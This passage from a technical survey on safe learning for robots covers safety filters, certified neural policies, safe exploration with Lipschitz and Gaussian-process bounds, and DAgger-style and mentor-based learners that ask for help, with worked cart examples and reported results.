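The policy with alternating updates was much safer than its demonstrator and slightly faster. Four of its six training runs produced a policy with no violations, although 120 runs without a violation are compatible with a violation rate of up to 2.5 per cent. In total, there was about one violation per hundred minutes of driving, a large improvement on plain imitation. Only the filtered demonstrator had none in total, and its laps took 1.6 per cent longer.

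The theory doesn't explain this success, because its conditions did not hold. The filter rejected the policy's action in only 6 to 7.5 per cent of the states used for safety steps. As a result, 88 to 95 per cent of the squared change caused by those steps occurred in states that needed no correction.

Cao and Borrelli traced the improvement to the data instead. They trained a new policy by plain imitation on the data that DAgger had collected while training with safety steps. This policy violated the constraint in 3.6 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for one trained on data from plain DAgger. The safety steps had changed how the policy drove during training, and therefore which states the demonstrator labelled. If this explanation is right, the method should help less when the data come from a fixed set of recordings.

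An earlier method by Cao, Joa and Borrelli (2025), described in *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing*, adds a penalty to the imitation loss and needs neither a filter nor a model of the car. They train one network to predict the next state and another to estimate the probability p that this state is safe. The penalty is −λ ln p. Every state in a successful run counts as safe. States in failed runs count as unsafe unless they are close to safe ones, because a run can be safe for a long time before it fails.

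This method also works when the policy sees only camera images and speeds. In one simulated race, its policy completed 50 laps in a row after about 80 rounds of training, while plain imitation never completed more than 10. The policy's laps took 18 per cent longer than the demonstrator's. The safety estimate depends on the accuracy of the classifier, which must be trained on failed runs. Choosing the penalty weight also still involves a trade-off between safety and imitation. The 2026 method is less sensitive to its weight once the weight is large enough, but it needs a working filter during training.

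### Policies certified by construction

A policy can run without a filter and still have a guarantee if training produces a proof along with the network. Yin, Seiler and colleagues (2020), in *Imitation Learning with Stability and Safety Guarantees*, do this for systems with known linear dynamics. They look for an ellipsoid of states,

{ x : xᵀPx ≤ 1 },

that lies entirely within the constraint, and require that xᵀPx falls at every step under the network's control. A run that starts inside the ellipsoid then never leaves it.

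This is hard to prove when the policy is a neural network, because it must hold for infinitely many states. The proof replaces each curved function in the network with two straight lines that enclose it. For inputs between −1 and 1, for example, the common function tanh(v) lies between 0.76v and v. The requirement then becomes a single condition on matrices, which a computer can check. Training alternates between improving the imitation and adjusting the certificate until the two are consistent. In a simulated aircraft example, the resulting network had a larger certified region than its demonstrator, but enlarging the region further made the imitation less accurate.

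This works only for small problems. The examples had two or four state variables and networks with 20 or 32 units. The number of unknowns in the certificate grows roughly with the square of the number of units, and the computation grows with the cube of the number of unknowns, so doubling the units makes it take about 64 times as long. At that rate, the racing network from the previous test, with 384 units, would need tens of millions of times as much computation as one with 20.

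The certificate also depends on the linear model. In one example, a pendulum may swing up to 2.5 radians (143 degrees) from upright. At that angle, the linear model overstates the effect of gravity about fourfold, so the proof doesn't hold for a real pendulum across that range. Training also stops when the network and the certificate agree only approximately. Engineers can correct this by holding the network fixed and searching for a new certificate, which is a much easier problem.

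*Formal Policy Learning from Demonstrations for Reachability Properties* (Ravanbakhsh, Sankaranarayanan and Seshia, 2019) keeps the proof separate from training. A verifier checks each candidate policy and either accepts it or returns a counterexample. If it returns a counterexample, the learner asks the demonstrator for more data and tries again.

*POLICEd RL* (2024) uses reinforcement learning rather than imitation and needs no formula for the dynamics. Suppose the cart must stay below 5 metres per second. The method defines a buffer just below the limit, say from 4.8 to 5, and forces the network's output there to be a linear function of the state, plus a constant. If the network brakes at 0.5 at one end of the buffer and at 1 at the other, it must brake everywhere in between, so the cart can't cross. In general, checking the corners of the buffer is enough, with a margin for how far the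 real dynamics depart from a linear approximation. On a simulated pendulum, the policy passed this check after 1,180 practice runs. An ordinary network with the same training never met the condition throughout the buffer.

The guarantee covers one linear constraint on a system without random disturbances, and it fails if the estimated margin is too small. The number of corners doubles with each added state variable, from 1,024 for ten variables to about a billion for thirty, so the method cannot handle camera images.

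The action must also affect the constrained quantity directly. Braking changes the cart's speed at once, but it changes the distance to the wall only through the speed. In *Learning to Provably Satisfy High Relative Degree Constraints for Black-Box Systems*, Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr (2024) extend the method to constraints that the action affects only indirectly, using the buffer to remove the system's momentum before the system reaches the limit. They tested the extension on a simulated pendulum and a simulated space shuttle landing.

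### Why a constraint in the gradient does not protect a learning robot

Like a Lagrange multiplier, a constraint in the gradient only adjusts the network's parameters and can't stop an unsafe command from reaching the motors. In Cao and Borrelli's racing test, nearly every test run during the first 90 of 300 training rounds violated the constraint, whether training used alternating updates or penalties. On a real track, the car would have crashed many times before the safety steps had much effect.

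*POLICEd RL* has the same limitation. Its guarantee holds only after the policy passes the check at every corner of the buffer, and until then the method relies on penalties. ActSafeGuard avoids the problem during training because it learns from recordings without moving a robot.

Geiger and Straehle's layer protects the car in training by replacing each unsafe action before the car executes it. The gradients that pass through the layer help the policy learn, but a non-differentiable filter would keep the car just as safe.

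## Can a learner obey the constraint while it is still collecting data?

Whether training is safe depends first on who controls the machine during data collection. In behaviour cloning the demonstrator does, so the policy poses no risk until it first controls the machine, but the risk can then be considerable. On the robot-arm benchmark *MANIGUARD* (2026), 6 to 21 per cent of successful runs broke the safety rule, depending on the fine-tuned policy. If engineers add such failures to the data and retrain, these runs also count as training, because the policy is still changing.

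Interactive imitation, adversarial imitation and reinforcement-learning fine-tuning all let an unfinished policy choose actions from the start. Fine-tuning improves a cloned policy through practice, which requires some randomness because a policy that only repeats itself can't discover better actions. As Li, Lei and colleagues explain in *Failure-Aware RL* (2026), this randomness also leads to broken objects and damaged robot arms.

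### Two worlds the learner cannot tell apart

Suppose the cart's track has a branch line that crosses a bridge and saves 20 seconds, but the demonstrator has never used it. Two possible worlds differ only in whether the bridge carries the cart or collapses. The bridge looks the same in both, and the demonstrator drives the same way.

1. A hard constraint must hold in every world that the learner cannot rule out.
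2. Until the cart crosses the bridge, the learner receives the same data in both worlds.
3. With the same data, the learner makes the same choices, or makes them with the same probabilities if it acts at random.
4. If it would ever try the sound bridge, it would therefore be just as likely to try the weak one, and the cart would fall.

A learner that must never fail can't cross the bridge in either world, so even if the bridge is sound, it never finds out. It must either know something in advance or give up using the bridge. Neither more demonstrations on the main line nor a better network would help. The demonstrator's avoidance of the bridge is evidence that it is unsafe only if the engineers know the demonstrator would have used a sound one.

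The argument does not apply to a soft constraint, which drops the first premise. If one such bridge in 1,000 is weak, a single crossing is well within a budget of 0.01. For stricter forms of safety, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, call this kind of learning "impossible without further assumptions". Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, say that such assumptions must let the learner learn about an action before trying it.

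### Smoothness and a safe place to start

One useful assumption is that similar actions have similar results. Suppose the learner wants to know how fast the cart can pass a marker 9 metres from the wall and still stop under full braking. It doesn't know how strong the brakes are. It does know that at 4 metres per second the cart stops 5 metres short, and that each extra metre per second uses up at most 3 metres of that distance. At a speed of 4 + x, the cart then has at least

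5 − 3x

metres left, so every speed up to 5.67 is safe before anyone has tried it. The learner tries 5.67, finds 0.97 metres left, and can extend the range to 5.99. It approaches the true limit of 6 without ever passing it.

The figure of 3 metres is a *Lipschitz constant*, an upper limit on how quickly the result can change. If the engineers had wrongly set it to 2, the learner would have tried 6.5 metres per second, and the cart would have hit the wall at 2.5. If they had set it to 30, the first step would have gained only 0.17 metres per second. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (2022) reports that setting the constant too low or too high can harm exploration.

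SafeOpt, an algorithm from 2015, uses this reasoning to search for the best setting of a controller. It fits a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives an estimate and a margin of error for every untested setting. It then tests a setting that it has certified as safe but whose estimate is still uncertain, updates the model, and certifies more settings. Because the margins of error hold only with a chosen probability, SafeOpt satisfies a chance constraint over the whole search, not a hard constraint.

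Even that guarantee is easy to lose. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, explain that the correct margins depend on an upper bound on the unknown function's complexity, which engineers can rarely derive. As far as they know, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had used a rule of thumb instead, which voids the guarantee. Their variant, LoSBO, instead bases safety on the Lipschitz constant, which limits how sharply the function can change. That seems the better choice for a machine, since an engineer can often work out how sharply a braking distance changes with speed.

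The search stops when the learner can't certify any more settings as safe. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), which applies SafeOpt to robot controllers, describes the best setting the learner can reach this way as the best any safe algorithm could find. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) points out that a better setting may lie in a separate safe region, beyond unsafe settings. The learner never explores that region because it can't get there in small safe steps.

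SafeOpt tests a whole controller in each run, and its search becomes difficult when there are many settings to tune. Berkenkamp and colleagues apply the same idea to individual states and actions. They use a *Lyapunov function*, which assigns each state a height, with the goal at zero. If every step leads downhill from all states below some height, a system that starts below that height stays there. The algorithm works as follows:

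1. It starts with a policy that is known to work in a small region around the goal.
2. It finds the actions that lead downhill even under the model's most pessimistic prediction.
3. It tries the most informative of these actions and updates the model.
4. It adjusts the policy to make the certified region as large as possible, and repeats the cycle.

On a simulated pendulum, this algorithm improved a neural-network policy without the pendulum ever falling. The guarantee again holds with a chosen probability, and only if the model's error margins are correct. The algorithm must also check a grid of states, which limits it to systems with few variables. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that instead plans a short trajectory, which must end in a set of states already known to be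 safe.

Demonstrations can supply the safe start that all these methods need, because they show a region where the demonstrator stayed safe. A clone of the demonstrator isn't necessarily a safe starting policy, since it may leave that region.

### Being able to return

Moldovan and Abbeel define safety by whether the machine can get back. A beginner with a model helicopter hovers just above the ground, where switching off the motor still ends in a soft landing. In the same way, an exploring policy is safe at level p if there is a return policy such that

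P(the machine reaches its starting state again) ≥ p,

when the operators recall the machine at a random moment. The probability covers both bad luck and uncertainty about which world the machine is in.

A single return policy has to work across the possible worlds. Moldovan and Abbeel illustrate this with two equally likely worlds in which a robot can move from its start to a place B. The way back leads through an upper passage in one world and a lower passage in the other. A way back exists in both worlds, but the robot doesn't know which passage it is, so either choice gets it home with a probability of only one half. If the required probability of return is 0.8, the robot must not go to B.

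The method doesn't require p = 1, because in most environments some very unlucky sequence of events could break the machine. Finding out whether any policy meets the requirement is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in general. The method therefore enforces a stricter condition that is easier to calculate, which rules out some safe exploration.

The learner must be able to return, and its route must be safe. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) combines both requirements for a simulated rover on a 120-by-70-metre area of Mars. A version without the return requirement soon reached a spot with no safe path to its next target. The full method avoided a crater and explored more than 80 per cent of the area it could safely reach.

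### A known model with a filter from the first step

The most direct way to enforce a hard constraint during training is to switch on a safety filter before training begins. If engineers have a valid model of the machine, the filter's guarantee holds for any policy, even an untrained one. Reinforcement learning researchers call this *shielding* when the filter blocks unsafe actions. *Constraint-manifold* methods instead redefine the actions so that every available command keeps the robot in states that satisfy the constraint.

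The filter resolves the two-worlds problem only where the model contains the necessary information. If the model doesn't include the bridge's strength, the filter has to forbid the bridge, just as a cautious learner would.

Learning can let the filter permit more. Suppose the engineers initially know only that the cart's full braking power lies between 1.5 and 2.5 metres per second squared. At 4 metres per second, the filter must keep the cart at least 5.3 metres from the wall. Ordinary braking far from the wall provides measurements without risk. If these narrow the range to between 1.9 and 2.1, the cart may come as close as 4.2 metres at the same speed. The constraint holds throughout, provided that the first range was correct and each later one still contains the true value.

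### Making the mistakes in a simulator

In a simulator, the learner can cross a weak bridge as often as it likes, but it learns only which bridges are weak in the simulator. Rabiei and colleagues note that a limit on average cost tends to degrade gradually as the model becomes less accurate, but that strict safety doesn't necessarily do so.

The usual precaution is *domain randomisation*, in which the program trains the policy in many versions of the simulator with different friction, masses or motor strengths. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, show why this can fail. It limits the average cost across the simulators, while the cost in the real world can be as high as

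simulated cost + (γL / (1 − γ)) · (average mismatch between simulated and real next states).

Here L bounds how quickly the expected future cost changes between states. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, even a small mismatch is multiplied by 99L.

Nobody can measure this mismatch without the real machine, so SPiDR uses the differences between simulators' predictions as a substitute. At every step it runs the same action in several simulators and adds the variance of the predicted next states, times a weight, to the cost. Suppose three simulators give the cart a full braking power of 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2. After a tenth of a second of full braking from 4 metres per second, they predict speeds of 3.82, 3.80 and 3.78. At half power the predictions differ by half as much, so the variance is a quarter as large. Stopping takes twice as many steps, so the total penalty is half that of a full-power stop.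 The penalty therefore favours policies that brake early and gently, which leaves braking power in reserve if the real brakes are weak.

As and colleagues trained policies entirely in simulation and tested them on a small race car and a four-legged robot. Policies trained with plain domain randomisation met the safety limit in simulation but clearly exceeded it on both real robots. Policies trained with their method, SPiDR, met the limit on both, and the four-legged robot completed all its trials without falling. With a rival method, RAMU, it followed its commands in only 12 per cent of trials and fell in the others.

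These are good results for policies that had never acted in the real world, but there were only five trials with the car and ten with the robot. The limit also applies to average cost, and the proof assumes that the penalty is at least as large as the effect of the real mismatch. The simulators may all share the same error. If they all model an unsound bridge as sound, their predictions about it match, and crossing it carries no penalty.

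A simulator can also prepare a robot for learning in the real world. *SLAC* (2025) first trains a set of actions in simulation, with penalties for collisions and excessive force, and the real robot then learns its task using these actions. A learned world model, like a simulator, doesn't match reality exactly, so a policy trained in one can still violate the constraint on a real robot. In *SafeDojo*, which trains its policy this way, about one in 13 successful runs on real robots involved a violation.

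### When the demonstrator takes over

In interactive imitation, a person who knows the task is already present. Several versions of DAgger use this person as a safeguard and differ in how they decide when to hand over control.

SafeDAgger, which Zhang and Cho (2016) describe in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trains a second network to predict whether the policy's action will differ from the demonstrator's by more than a threshold. If so, the demonstrator drives, and the program adds only these situations to the training data. In a racing simulator, this led to more laps without a crash than plain DAgger, with fewer queries to the demonstrator. But the protection depends on the second network's accuracy. Zhang and Cho also measured differences only in steering, so a policy that steered correctly but failed to brake would have counted as safe.

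EnsembleDAgger, by Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), adds a measure of doubt. It trains several networks on the same data and compares their proposals. In the notation of *CubeDAgger* (2025), a later method that builds on it, the policy may act only if

|a − a_π| ≤ Δ and σ ≤ σ_max,

where a is the demonstrator's action, a_π the networks' average proposal and σ the standard deviation of their proposals. Networks tend to agree in situations that resemble the training data and to disagree elsewhere, so a large σ suggests unfamiliar territory. Menda and colleagues assume that unfamiliar states are more dangerous because a careful demonstrator keeps away from danger.

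This assumption often holds, but it cannot support a hard guarantee. Suppose the demonstrator regularly brakes at the last moment. At 4 metres from the wall and 4 metres per second, full braking at 2 metres per second squared is the only safe action. The networks were trained on many such states and all output 1.85. With Δ at 0.2, the policy passes both tests, but if it keeps braking at 1.85, the cart hits the wall at 1.1 metres per second. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that demonstrators must sometimes pass close to danger. They say that some thresholds would make the rule safe in every state, but give no method for finding them.

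The two-worlds argument also applies to doubt. The networks' disagreement depends only on the data, which are the same in both worlds, so a threshold on doubt leads to the same decision in both. The threshold can keep the policy off the bridge by forbidding everything unfamiliar, but using it to let the policy act assumes that low doubt means low danger.

Human-gated DAgger leaves the decision to the person, who takes control on seeing danger and keeps it until the machine is safe again. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, recorded the networks' doubt at each takeover and used the average over the last quarter of these as a threshold. They then started a trained policy in simulated traffic from states on either side of it:

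| Start | Collisions per 1,000 metres | Road departures per 1,000 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt below the threshold | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Doubt above the threshold | 7.5 | 12.1 |

Doubt is clearly a useful warning sign, but even the low-doubt starts led to a collision about every 1.6 kilometres.

A human gate also requires the human to react quickly enough. At 4 metres per second, the cart travels 4 metres before it starts to brake if the person watching takes one second to notice a problem and react. The person would have to take over at least 8 metres from the wall, when the policy may not have done anything visibly wrong. Kelly and colleagues say their method is unsuitable where the expert can't quickly recognise and respond to danger. In their tests on a real car, the obstacles existed only in simulation, and a separate safety driver was on board.

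A gate would give a hard guarantee if it handed control to the demonstrator before every action that could lead to a state the demonstrator can't recover from. Such a gate would be a safety filter with the demonstrator as its backup plan, and it would need a model to predict the next state.

### How many violations happen during training

Most studies measure safety only after training, so their results don't show what the robot did before then. Two papers from 2026 count failures during training.

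In *SLowRL*, Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned simulation-trained policies for a four-legged robot. A filter monitored the robot's posture and switched to a separately trained recovery policy if the robot tilted too far. They also left the original network unchanged and trained only a small correction to each layer, which reduced the number of adjustable parameters by about 99 per cent. The table shows the average number of falls and crashes per training run, over four runs.

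| Method | Trotting | Jumping |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters, no filter | 14.25 | 69 |
| All parameters, with filter | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| Small correction, with filter | 0 | 2 |

The filter alone prevented about half of the failures in trotting and three quarters in jumping. It has no model for proving that the recovery policy, a network trained in simulation, will work. Restricting how much the learner's policy could change removed most of the remaining failures, probably because the robot stayed close to behaviour that already worked.

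Daneshmand and colleagues report a zero-failure rate in all runs, but their figures for jumping contradict this. They don't specify whether they counted failures in simulation or on the real robot. Even the absence of failures in trotting is weak evidence, since four runs without a failure are compatible with failures in up to 53 per cent of training runs.

Li and colleagues studied robot arms that push objects near walls or obstacles, or kick a ball inside a boundary. They count failures that a person has to fix, such as a broken object or a ball out of reach. Their method, FARL, uses a learned world model to predict the risk of failure over the next few steps. If the risk is too high, a recovery policy acts instead, and FARL trains the main policy on the recovery policy's actions.

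On a real arm, with 50 training runs per task, FARL reduced failures by 73 per cent compared with the same fine-tuning without protection. In simulation the average reduction was 44 per cent, but FARL still had 879 to 3,393 failed runs per million steps, depending on the task, or one every 300 to 1,100 steps. At the real arm's pace of about five actions a second, that would be a failure every one to four minutes.

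FARL learned to recognise failures from examples. For the real-world tasks, a person deliberately steered the arm into typical failures, recording 40 to 80 per task in 10 to 20 minutes. These recordings supply the prior knowledge that safe demonstrations lack, because they show which actions end badly. They are easy to collect when the failure is a ball rolling out of bounds or a block (standing in for something fragile) touching a wall, but nobody can record them for a robot that must never strike a person.

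## Can asking the demonstrator for help replace a known model?

A demonstrator who knows which actions are dangerous can safely teach this to a learner by answering its questions. Interactive imitation already uses such a demonstrator, but without a proof that its rules hand over control in time. A small theoretical literature, which usually calls the demonstrator a *mentor*, studies how many questions a learner needs to ask if it has no model of the machine or its surroundings.

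### A chance of catastrophe at every step

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, describe a learner that sees a new situation x at each step and either acts or asks. If it asks, the mentor shows what to do. The payoff μ(x, a) is the probability that action a causes no catastrophe in situation x, where a catastrophe is any irreparable harm. The chance of getting through all T steps is the product

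μ(x₁, a₁) · μ(x₂, a₂) · … · μ(x_T, a_T).

Most learning theory adds payoffs instead, which hides the danger. A learner with a payoff of 0.999 at every step has a high average payoff but less than a 0.01 per cent chance of surviving 10,000 steps.

The learner's *regret* is the mentor's product minus the learner's. Plaut and colleagues want both the regret and the share of steps on which the learner asks for help to approach zero as the planned length T grows. A learner could easily achieve the first alone by always asking, or the second alone by never asking.

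The learner never observes the payoffs, because in reality people see whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. Nobody has to write the constraint down either. The learner has only the mentor's answers, so it needs some way to apply them to new situations. The assumption that allows this is *local generalisation*:

|μ(x, mentor's action in x) − μ(x, mentor's action in x′)| ≤ L · distance(x, x′).

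Reusing an answer from a similar situation adds little risk. The constant L limits how quickly the risk can change, as the Lipschitz constant does in safe exploration.

### Why a few questions are not enough in general

Local generalisation isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which a learner asks for help approaches zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1. In that worst case, the mentor is perfectly safe but the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. This is true even if the learner knows L and all the situations in advance.

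The proof constructs a mentor whose answers give the learner very little information about other situations. Suppose the situations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the learner makes a million decisions but asks only 1,000 questions. The proof divides the range into about 31,600 sections, and a coin toss for each section decides which of two actions is right there. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section and most dangerous in the middle, where it causes a catastrophe with a probability of 1 in 63,000 if L = 1.

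An answer in one section reveals nothing about the others. The learner therefore has to guess in about 97 per cent of the sections, and it guesses wrong in about half of them. That makes some 484,000 wrong decisions, with an average risk of about 1 in 126,000. The chance of surviving them all is

(1 − 1/126,000)^484,000 ≈ 2 per cent.

The number of sections must lie between the number of questions and the number of steps. With only 1,000 sections, the learner could ask once in each. With a million, the wrong action would carry so little risk that a learner that always chose it would still have at least a 61 per cent chance of surviving.

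### When asking works

The construction works only if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues exclude this by assuming that the policy belongs to a known class that is learnable when mistakes are harmless.

Suppose the mentor drives the cart at normal speed when the track is dry enough and slows it down otherwise. The learner knows this rule but not the wetness threshold, which could be any of 1,024 values. If the learner always follows the majority of the remaining candidates and then hears the right answer, it makes at most 10 mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of the candidates. This worst-case number of mistakes is the *Littlestone dimension* d of the class. Either d must be finite, or the class must have a finite *VC dimension*, a less demanding measure of complexity, and the situations must not concentrate too heavily in any small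 region.

The algorithm does the following at each step:

1. It draws one candidate policy at random, favouring those that have matched the mentor's answers so far, and notes the action it proposes.
2. With a small fixed probability, it asks the mentor anyway and lowers the weight of every candidate that was wrong.
3. It also asks if the situation is unfamiliar, meaning that no stored situation in which the mentor chose the proposed action lies within a set distance.
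4. If it has not asked, it takes the proposed action.

The random checks limit how many mistakes the learner makes, and the familiarity test limits how dangerous each one can be, so the total added risk is at most the product of the two limits. For situations described by n variables, ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)) while the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). With one variable and a million steps, these expressions equal 0.01 and 100,000.

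### When one mistake affects everything after it

This first result evaluates the mentor in the states that the learner reached, so a learner that has driven into a dead end is compared with a mentor placed in the same dead end. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the learner with a mentor that starts from the same state and follows its own course. It also includes an ordinary reward, so the learner has to do the task as well as stay safe.

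In this setting, the total risk over a run must approach zero, not just the risk per step. Suppose a run lasts T steps and the mentor earns 1 per step, but one wrong action drops the robot into a pit, where it earns nothing for the rest of the run. If the chance of a wrong action at each step is 1/√T, that chance vanishes as T grows, but the expected number of wrong actions is √T, so the robot is almost certain to fall in early on. If p is the chance of falling in at any time during the run, the robot can lose up to pT in total, or p per step, so the loss per step vanishes only if p does.

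The theorem states this as

regret in reward ≤ (T + 1) · R,

where R is the total regret in avoiding catastrophe, measured as a sum over all steps. The same kind of algorithm achieves an R that shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)), so the regret in reward grows more slowly than T. The number of questions grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). With one variable and a million steps, that is about 32,000 questions instead of 100,000, although the expression for the added risk rises from 1 to about 3 per cent.

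The total risk is lower when the *planned* run is longer, because the learner then applies a stricter familiarity test from the beginning, although risk can only accumulate within a single run.

### What a given level of risk costs

The 2025 proof contains intermediate bounds that make it possible to calculate this trade for the wet track. Let wetness run from 0 to 1, let k be the expected number of random checks, and let ε be the distance beyond which a situation counts as unfamiliar. Then

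added risk ≤ L · ε · d · T/k,

questions ≤ k + d · T/k + 2 · (1/ε + 1).

The last term is the number of points, for two possible answers, that fit between 0 and 1 if those with the same answer are more than ε apart. With a million decisions, L = 1 and d = 10, the cheapest combinations are:

| Limit on added risk | Random checks | Distance that triggers a question | Questions in total | Share of steps |
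|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14,100 | 0.00014 | 29,000 | 3% |
| 1% | 44,700 | 0.000045 | 90,000 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 141,000 | 0.000014 | 283,000 | 28% |
| 0.01% | 447,000 | 0.0000045 | 894,000 | 89% |

Each tenfold reduction in risk takes about three times as many questions, and no row in the table reaches zero risk. For a risk of 1 in 100,000 over the whole run, the bound exceeds a million questions, so the learner might as well ask every time.

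The learner also asks most of its questions early. In the second row, if wetness varies evenly, it asks for help in at least 95 per cent of its first 1,000 decisions, because almost every situation is still unfamiliar. Recorded demonstrations could replace many of these early questions, and Plaut and colleagues suggest adding them in future work.

The number of questions needed rises steeply with the number of variables. With two variables, covering all situations at the distance in the second row would take roughly a billion questions. For an arm with seven joint angles and seven speeds, the share of steps on which the learner asks a question shrinks as T^(−1/30), ignoring constants, so it would take 10^30 steps to reach 10 per cent. The 2025 paper acknowledges that its bounds are "only barely sublinear" when there are many variables, and that the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

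### Bounds relative to the demonstrator

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a learner that decides when to ask for help without a measure of similarity. The learner starts with a list of candidate models of the demonstrator, each of which gives the probability of every action after any history. It updates its confidence in each candidate whenever the demonstrator acts. It then considers all candidates above a relative confidence threshold α, takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it, and asks for help with the probability left over. For example, if one of these candidates gives braking 90 per cent and coasting 10, and another gives braking 60 and coasting 40, the learner brakes with a probability of 60 per cent, coasts with 10, and asks with the remaining 30.

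As long as the true model is among the candidates under consideration, the learner never chooses an action with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. It therefore never takes an action that the demonstrator would never take. If w is the confidence that the learner initially gives the true model, this model stays under consideration for ever with a probability of at least

1 − α/w.

This result is strong for a prohibition that the demonstrator always respects. The guarantee is a chance constraint over an endless run, and a smaller α makes failure less likely but requires asking the demonstrator more questions.

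The guarantee is much weaker for accidents that the demonstrator occasionally has. Cohen and colleagues bound the probability of any event under the learner, given its probability under the demonstrator. The bound approaches zero as the demonstrator's probability does, but extremely slowly. With two actions, two equally likely candidates, α = 0.01 and 1,000 steps, it falls below 1 only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is less than about 10^−21,000. The bound proves that the learner cannot make sufficiently rare events common, but it is too loose to be useful as a safety figure.

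The learner did far better than this in a toy simulation of choosing restaurants for a travel agency's three fussy clients. With about half a million candidate models, it asked about 487 times per run over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, or for about 4 per cent of the recommendations, and no client left. The theorem's limit on questions was too loose to rule out asking at every step. These guarantees also require the true demonstrator to match one of the candidates exactly, which Cohen and colleagues admit is often unrealistic.

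*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses the mentor as evidence of what is safe, so the learner doesn't have to copy the mentor's overall performance. The mentor must never take an action that permanently reduces what the learner can achieve, and must take the best long-term action with at least some small probability in every state. The learner has a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the mentor. It repeatedly draws one and follows the best policy for it. The learner takes an action itself only if the mentor might take the same action under every hypothesis it hasn't discarded. Otherwise, the mentor chooses.

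A mentor who drives the cart too slowly 99 times out of 100 can therefore still teach the learner the best speed. A learner alone could tell whether a bridge is sound only by crossing it, but one crossing by the mentor is enough to show that it is.

If the learner plans 16 times further ahead, Kosoy's bound on the average loss halves and the bound on the number of questions doubles. Both bounds also grow at least as fast as N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses, so going from 10 to 1,000 hypotheses raises them at least a thousandfold. The result covers only finite numbers of states and actions.

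### What the mentor has to provide

All these guarantees depend on the mentor's own safety. If the mentor causes a catastrophe in 2 per cent of runs and the added risk is at most 1 per cent, the learner may cause one in up to 3 per cent of runs. Plaut and colleagues say that if an application has no almost perfectly safe mentor, it may be better to avoid it. Kosoy's condition is stricter, since even one unsafe habit of the mentor's would count as proof that the habit is safe. A mentor who doesn't know that a bridge is weak will cross it, and the learner may then do the same.

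*Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) tested the effect of bad advice in simulation. In the worst case, data from an expert who chose at random among the wrong actions did not help the learner. An expert who usually acted as if in a different world made the learner perform worse than it would have without help.

The theorems also assume that the answer arrives before the learner has to act. As with a human gate, any delay means the cart has to either ask farther from the wall or stop before asking. Either way, the engineers have to know how well the cart brakes.

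Local generalisation is a demanding assumption near a hard limit, because risk can change abruptly there. At 4 metres per second, the cart can brake gently and still stop safely from 4.2 metres away from the wall, but the same braking from 4 metres makes a collision certain. When a mentor brakes as gently as safety allows, the risk can jump from 0 to 1 over an arbitrarily small distance, so no finite L exists.

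A mentor would solve this problem by keeping a margin, so that each action would also be safe in every state within a distance r. A learner that asks whenever it has no matching answer within r would then take only safe actions, and the constraint would be guaranteed to hold in every run. For the cart's two variables, this might take only a few hundred questions. But someone has to know r, which usually requires a model of the machine. Asking can therefore replace much of the model, such as a map of which situations are dangerous, but someone still has to know how far each answer applies and how the learner can wait safely for the next one.

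### Do learners ask at the right moment?

The familiarity test assumes that the learner can measure how similar two situations are. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested several substitutes for this measure in CoinRun, a video game. They trained an agent on levels where a coin always lay at the far right, then moved the coin elsewhere. A second network, trained on the new levels, acted as the mentor.

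Asking for help improved the results, but an agent that asked when it was uncertain about its next action usually asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Asking at random moments worked better, and about as well as asking when a detector flagged an unusual observation. The agent's internal representation apparently didn't include the coin, so a coin in the middle of a level didn't register as unfamiliar. Better timing was possible, since a rule trained directly on the new levels did much better than all the other methods. It asked in 11.4 per cent of steps when the coin was visible and never when it was not.

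*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 23 methods in 19 simulated environments. The learner could not practise with the expert before the test. No method was consistently the best, and all performed substantially worse than they would have with the best possible timing of requests for help.

Recent robots have the same difficulty. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), an agent controlling a real robot could ask its operator for help, such as moving a fryer. It still swung the back of the robot into a cabinet while turning in place. After that, it began checking the area that each movement of the base would sweep.

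A mentor may also be too expensive or unavailable. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies a learner that can only follow an existing policy or abstain for a reward of zero. The paper proves that a learner that always acts at the first step, however unfamiliar the situation, can have an infinite expected loss. If every situation is very unfamiliar, no algorithm can safely learn when to act, and it is best to always abstain. The paper's algorithm acts only within a trusted region around familiar situations, and its average regret approaches zero for any fixed distribution of situations.

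This learner finds out what an action does only by taking it, so the algorithm has to tolerate some limited harm and therefore doesn't enforce a hard constraint. The algorithm also requires abstaining to be safe in every situation.

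## What if the constraint cannot be stated over measured quantities?

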